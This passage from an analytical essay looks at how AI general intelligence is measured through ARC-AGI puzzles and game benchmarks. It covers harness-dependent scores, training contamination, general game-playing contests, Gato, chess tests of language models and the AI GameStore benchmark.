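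In 2024, programs that continued to train while working on the test reached 53.5%. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then scored much higher than earlier general-purpose models.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but often combines several rules in one puzzle. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, up from 30. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by July 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in September.

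Some of this improvement may again come from training on similar puzzles rather than from learning more efficiently. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this kind of training, deliberate or not, has affected both versions.

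Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. But ARC puzzles and discussions of them are easy to find online, and the fact that a model knows the colour codes doesn't show how much of its score comes from practice.

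### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet suggested a better format, in which the test-taker would keep trying new examples and the score would be the amount of feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes close to this. It has 135 small turn-based games, played on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

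Only 25 of the games are public. The others are harder and use different mechanics. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 of them, called the semi-private set, and reserves another 55 for its competition.

If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the bonus for using fewer actions than the person. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning does not lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

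Suppose a game has five levels and the human figure is 20 actions on each. System A finishes every level but takes 40 actions on each, so it scores 25%. System B takes 20 actions on each of the first three levels and never finishes the fourth, so it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. B scores higher although A completed the game, so an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't the share of games or levels a system can solve.

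The human figures come from tests in which ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, which is what it means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. An average person would score well below 100%, because many people don't finish, and the human figure is roughly the median among those who do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

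When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading language model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Foundation's revised paper, from April, puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The revised paper also uses an easier human baseline, which is about the median of the testers who finished instead of the second-best of the ten testers.

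Small specialised programs had done better in a trial run in 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the image. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 12.58%, and that more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games. The trial used only three hidden games, so we can't compare this score directly with later ones. Still, a program built to learn games can beat a much broader language model at them.

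AlphaZero's method would have failed because it needs the rules in advance. A version that didn't need them would still have to learn far faster, because the Foundation stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as a human does.

Language models improved very quickly after that. The next table gives their official scores on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5's score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the blogger Alberto.

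| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months. As of early October 2026, no later model seems to have a higher official score than Astra.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model and the games were the same, but the two harnesses keep different information from one move to the next.

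The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, but doesn't preserve the private reasoning behind earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning and replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

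OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. After every move, the model had to work out the game again without its earlier plans. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 pictures. With its reasoning retained and its history compacted, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

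ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. Memory between moves therefore mattered much more than the amount of reasoning before each move.

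In the Standard column, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

A score is hard to interpret unless you know which harness produced it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including one by her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still an enormous improvement, and the harness can't explain it because both models used the same one.

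The popular comparison in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* is also flawed, because it sets Sol's 38.3% on the easier public games against Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

The claim that Astra learns as efficiently as people also depends on the harness. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This description is based on results from the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

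ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where the model must decide what to write down. That harness is also better for comparing different companies' models, because they all work under the same conditions. But the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter is closer to how they played. It also better reflects what customers can get from the model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is sensible.

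Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. It raised the model's score on a variant of one public game from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. The researchers' knowledge had helped the system with one kind of game without making it better at learning games in general.

According to The Decoder, Chollet made a similar distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost.

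Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, compared with the official 30.2%. The higher figure is hard to assess because outside developers can normally play only the public games, and anyone can score 100% on those by replaying a person's moves. ARC Prize has published a program that does this, to show that public scores are weak evidence.

### Training for the format

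Developers can train a model on similar games even when the test games are private. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company could have trained it on examples of exploring, discovering rules and recovering from mistakes in similar puzzles. ARC Prize instead attributed Opus 5's improvement to stronger logical reasoning.

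Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, offer some support for the sceptics. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 could state the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game with a more unusual combination of rules. Ning thinks we'd expect this pattern from training on one type of game, although his test can't identify what Anthropic trained on.

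The two explanations are compatible, because practice on thousands of varied games could make a model better at reasoning about new ones. People who have played many video games probably also learn a new one faster. Chollet's formula would count this practice as prior knowledge, but ARC-AGI-3 scores count only the actions taken during the test.

This omission matters because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) claims that counting actions would make it possible to formally compare how efficiently people and AI learn. The count covers E, the experience a system gains in the game, but not P, the knowledge it already has. ARC's designers tried to solve this by relying only on knowledge everyone has from birth, but they can't make a model forget what it has read about games, mazes and programming. Astra's result therefore shows that it learns these games from few actions given everything it already knows,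 not that it needed as little experience overall as a person.

The score also doesn't account for computation. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency one could measure. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on Astra's 99.9%, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. It paid its human testers far less, under $18 per game including the bonus for finishing.

### Whether the puzzles stand for general intelligence

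ARC Prize doesn't treat Astra's score as proof of AGI. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that solving the benchmark would not be enough, and it repeated this in September. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a game. Still, once the leading models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could finish.

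The way a game looks may also account for part of its difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games to show the player short pieces of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official games, needed an average of 29 steps per level in these versions, compared with 47 for people. Some of the puzzles were too spatial to reproduce exactly, and five games are a small sample, but the result suggests that Gemini's low official score partly reflected trouble with grids rather than an inability to discover rules.

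The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, arguing that the format wasn't holding models back, since Opus 4.6 could solve one of the original games with the Duke harness. This shows that the model could read the grids well enough for that game when a person had supplied the strategy. But a different format might still have made it easier for the model to find a strategy by itself.

A test of learning efficiency can be valid without predicting which answers users prefer. This is one reply to Dhar and colleagues' objection that ARC scores don't track users' votes on LMArena. The two tests measure different things, since people may prefer an answer because it is clear or friendly, and most of their questions don't require learning a new rule from three examples.

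But that reply isn't enough, because Chollet did hope ARC would predict something useful. He wrote in 2019 that a program with human-level results on ARC could probably learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He also wrote that a good benchmark must predict success on real tasks, and acknowledged that ARC had not yet met this requirement.

The Foundation now argues that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models, which soon became very useful for programming. This supports the test, but it's weaker evidence than a study comparing many models' ARC scores with their success at learning new jobs.

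Learning efficiency is also only one part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency but accepts that learning quickly is one sign of it. For measuring generality, the choice of tasks is a bigger problem. A system could learn every grid game after a few moves and still be slow to learn a language or a trade. Chollet's formula allows for this by averaging over a scope of tasks, but the ARC tests cover only a small part of the scope he had in mind.

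Chollet also proposed a way to test game-playing programs. After developers have trained a program on one game, an outsider invents several variants that need new strategies, and the program's score depends on how much practice it needs to play them well. We could test AlphaZero by changing how the knight moves and counting the games it needs to reach a given strength again. A language model could take the same test if it already played ordinary chess well enough.

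## Testing language models on games

Games are the most direct way to compare a text predictor with a game player, because a language model can write a move and a program can check it. Researchers were testing programs on many different games before language models could finish a game of chess.

### Programs that play many games

In 2005, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a competition in general game playing. Each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game, written in a formal language based on logic, and had to play it without human help. The rules of tic-tac-toe, for example, are that every cell starts blank, a player may mark a blank cell on their turn, and three marks in a line win. The organisers wanted the programs to do more of the thinking that programmers usually did for them.

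In the General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, programs played video games without being given the rules. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, explain that contests built around a single game tend to produce specialists. In a car-racing contest that ran for more than five years, the cars got faster, but the programs relied more and more on engineering that was useful only in that game. The General Video Game AI competition therefore used new games every time. Programs received the positions of objects and, in the main contest, could try out moves in a simulator. They had 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

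The best program on each game gets 25 points, the second 18, the third 15, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The organisers add up the points over ten games, which favours programs that do fairly well at everything. A program that comes third in every game gets 150 points, while one that wins four games and finishes outside the top ten in the other six gets 100.

*Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2016) compared the 23 programs and 49 games described in the section on general factors, and found no program that was good at every game. Nearly all the programs beat some of the games, but four games were never beaten by any program. NovTea was the best program overall in several groups of games, yet it came first on only about a third of the games in those groups. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which used the same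 data, notes that no algorithm dominates all the others. Any overall ranking of these programs therefore depends on which games the organisers include.

One solution is to combine several specialists. YOLOBOT, which won four of the eight single-player contests up to 2018, has a component that selects which sub-program plays. But even the best entries rarely won more than about half of their games, and most algorithm improvements helped with only some games. When researchers made the simulator inaccurate or sometimes replaced a program's chosen move, the leading programs played worse and simple sample programs topped the ranking. In a 2018 contest without a simulator, the two entries did little better than a program that moved at random.

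### Gato

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network that could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same parameters. Like GPT-3, it learned to predict the next token in a sequence, but its tokens could also stand for parts of an image, button presses or the forces on a robot's joints. When Gato played a game, it received the screen as tokens and predicted the button press a good player would make next. The software around it carried out that press and sent back the new screen.

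DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks. For most of the games and control tasks, the training examples came from specialist programs that had already learned the task. DeepMind scored Gato on a scale where a random player gets 0% and the specialist gets 100%. If random play earns 200 points in a game and the specialist earns 1,000, a score of 50% means 600 points. Gato reached at least 50% on more than 450 tasks.

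Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, claimed that scale was the only remaining obstacle to AGI. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* was sceptical, noting that Gato was generally worse than models built for one task and that nobody knew how many tasks would make a system general, or whether anyone could list them all. Gato's count of 604 tasks has the same problem as the counts for MMLU and BIG-bench, since it depends on how the designers divide up the tasks.

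Other critics asked whether Gato was any more general than a folder of all the specialists with a short program that picks the right one. They accepted that DeepMind had compressed many skills into one network. But in DeepMind's experiments, training on text and images helped Gato little with new control tasks, and leaving them out could improve the results. Gato's defenders replied that the specialists would not always be available, because some training examples came from people or from programs that nobody could run any more. They also expected a larger network to transfer more from one task to another.

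The critics were right about Gato, the 2022 system, but their objection is about how it learns rather than the range of tasks it can do. If generality means how evenly a system's success is spread across tasks, Gato is as general as a collection of equally skilled specialist models. The two would score differently on a test of learning efficiency only if training on one task helped Gato learn another faster, and there was little sign that it did.

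### Illegal moves

A text predictor can play chess by continuing a written record of the moves, but the moves it writes may be illegal. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested an early chess player based on GPT-2, which lost every game against the weakest level of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves.

*ChessArena* (2025) measured how often newer models fail in this way. A reply can be unreadable, meaning the software can't find a move in the required format, or it can contain an illegal move. The table compares results with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt. The mode determines how a model plays, for example whether it plays blindfold.

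| Model and mode | List of legal moves | Unreadable | Illegal | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| o3, blindfold | No | 7.4% | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | No | 0% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

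o3 rarely chose an illegal move, but in standard mode half of its replies were unreadable. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model adapted for chess, wrote in the right format but often broke the rules unless it could choose from a list of legal moves. Counting only lost games would make both problems look like weakness at chess.

Even a low failure rate matters over a whole game. If 97.6% of a model's replies are legal and failures are independent, it has a 38% chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal reply. Testers therefore usually let a model try again after an illegal reply.

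*ChessArena* ranked Maia-1100 first, ahead of o3. Maia-1100 is a small chess engine trained to imitate human players rated around 1100, so it is far weaker than the best engines.

### Language models and engines on one scale

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave language models more help. On each turn, a model could get the current board, get the legal moves or make a move. It had up to ten rounds of conversation per turn, with three attempts at a valid action in each round. It wasn't given the earlier moves of the game.

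The first opponent chose its moves at random. Each of 44 models played 30 games against it, and only models trained to reason at length scored above 50%. The reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, while the others won 0.7%. The others lost 71.9% of their games because they didn't follow the instructions, and most of the rest were draws. Qwen2.5-Max, for example, drew 96.7% of its games because it could keep playing but couldn't force checkmate. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium reasoning setting.

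To rate the better models, Kolasani and colleagues used Dragon 1, a chess engine with 25 skill levels. They put level 1 at an Elo rating of about 250 on Chess.com's scale, and each further level 125 points above the one before. For each model, they then looked for the rating at which the Elo formula predicts its actual total score.

Suppose a model scores 9 points in ten games against an engine rated 250, and 4 points in ten games against one rated 750. A player rated 667 would expect about 9.2 points from the first set of games and 3.8 from the second. These also total 13, so the model's estimated rating is 667.

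The highest estimate was 758, for o3 at its low reasoning setting, which is slightly above the average player's rating. The next table shows how many points a player rated 758 would expect to score in 100 games against different levels of the engine.

| Dragon 1 level | Approximate rating | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 95 |
| 5 | 750 | 51 |
| 10 | 1375 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 3250 | 0.00006 |

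The gap between o3 and the engine's top level is 2,492 rating points, which implies that o3 would score one point in about 1.7 million games. This is an extrapolation, because Kolasani and colleagues tested no model above level 10, and the rating of level 25 is calculated by assuming that each level adds 125 points. Even if the estimate is wrong by several hundred points, the engine would still win practically every game.

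Ratings from different tests of language models are much harder to compare. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model than o3. If the scales were the same, GPT-3.5 Turbo would score more than 99 points out of 100 against o3. Differences between the tests more likely explain the gap. A full record of the game resembles the chess games in a model's training text, whereas the models in *LLM CHESS* saw only the current position and had to use a set of commands. The ratings also came from different engines and different groups of players.

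A low rating doesn't rule out strong chess from next-token prediction. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a Llama-family language model trained on chess, which would make it stronger than about 90% of grandmasters. But this is a different network from the original Llama, so anyone crediting one system with both grandmaster chess and good essays has to show that the same network still writes well after the chess training.

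*ChessQA* (2025) mentions another kind of test, Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play one another. Such games can rank the models, but they don't place them on the same scale as engines unless an engine of known strength also plays. The published ratings above are for models from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 may be much stronger.

### A test made from popular games

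A model's chess rating may be a poor guide to its ability at other games. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on all the games that people could design for one another, with more weight on those that people are more likely to create and spread. Legg and Hutter's universal measure gives the most weight to tasks that a short program can specify, including many that nobody would want to play. Ying and colleagues argue that human games are a better choice because people design them to practise skills they need elsewhere.

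For a first version of the test, the researchers took 7,500 games from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept popular games with high ratings, then had a language model select those suitable for a short test. A game had to be playable within a few minutes, have a numerical score and require little special knowledge, which ruled out poker. Another language model wrote simplified versions of the 100 selected games, and the researchers played and corrected them. A new game took about half an hour to make, so the test can keep growing. The researchers keep 90% of the games private.

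The 106 human participants played ten games each, for two minutes per game, so each game had about 11 players. Their median score on each game counts as 100. Seven models also played two minutes of each game, but the software paused the game every second to let the model choose its next actions. The models received recent screenshots and could keep notes.

The best model's overall score was 8.5. Ying and colleagues calculated this as the geometric mean of its scores across the games, counting any score below 1 as 1. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and scored between 10 and 30 on most of the others.

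Suppose a model scores 25 on 65 games and 0 on the other 35. With each zero raised to the minimum of 1, the geometric mean is 25 to the power of 0.65, or 8.1, which is close to the best model's actual result. The plain average would be about 16. If the researchers had used a minimum of 0.1 instead, the geometric mean would fall to 3.6. As with Fourati's measure, the overall score depends heavily on the number that replaces a zero, so the results for individual games are more informative.

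The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. They came close to human scores mainly on games that made high demands on only one ability. They did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, where reactions matter little, as on other games. This suggests that slow reactions weren't the main cause of the low scores, although a model had to plan a whole second ahead even with the pauses.

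The selection is biased because it includes only casual games played with just a keyboard, and action games are the largest group. Popularity in an app shop is a reasonable way to choose games that people enjoy, but popular games don't necessarily represent the other things people do. A two-minute session is too short to show whether a model could become good at a game over weeks.

These results will also go out of date quickly. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came before the large gains in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

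### Whether a missing input should count as a zero

AlphaZero's chess network would get the minimum score on all 100 of these games, and it couldn't answer an essay question either. This comparison may seem unfair, because people have adapted games for language models, but nobody has built an adapter that lets a chess engine write essays. Kolasani and colleagues wrote software that describes the board in text, and Ying and colleagues paused the games.

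But such an adapter wouldn't help. Suppose a program translates an essay question into an arrangement of chess pieces, gives it to AlphaZero's network and translates the chosen moves back into words. The result would be nonsense, because the network has learned nothing that connects those moves with the subject of the essay. An adapter that produced a good essay would have to write the essay itself, so the essay would show the adapter's ability rather than the network's.

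A text-only model that gets zero on a picture puzzle may succeed if someone describes the picture in words without solving the puzzle. The zero correctly shows that the model can't see, but it can underestimate the model's reasoning. A fair way to interpret a zero is to ask whether a simple change of format would raise it.

Leaving tasks out of a system's score when it can't take them as input would reward narrow systems. Suppose a test has one chess task and nine written ones, all with equal weight. A chess engine scores 100% on chess, while a language model scores 20% on chess and 60% on each written task. The engine would average 100% because only chess would count towards its score, while the language model would average 56%.

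| System | Share of tasks it can attempt | Average on those tasks | Average with zeros for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Language model | 100% | 56% | 56% |

Without the zeros, the engine looks almost twice as good as the language model. We should count the zeros when measuring generality, because accepting many kinds of task is a large part of being general. Zeros are less useful for measuring how far a system is from learning a task, since a chess engine and a program that does nothing both score zero on essays. The last column is the product of the two before it, so publishing those two figures separately gives readers more information.

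Language models can also use other programs, which gives them another advantage. A chess engine has no way to pass an essay question to a language model, but a language model that can run software could send a chess position to Stockfish and play the move it gets back. O'Reilly suggests a similar combination, in which a chess model finds the moves and a language model answers questions about them. As with memory tools, the engine should count only if it comes with the system.

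In fast games, a language model may unfairly score zero because it replies too slowly. The General Video Game AI competition disqualifies any program that takes more than 50 milliseconds over a move, and the models tested by Ying and colleagues typically needed at least a few seconds for each reply. Under the competition's rules, all seven would have been disqualified regardless of their skill. Pausing the game while the model replies is a reasonable way to test whether it can plan and remember, but a score from a paused game doesn't show that the model could play at normal speed.
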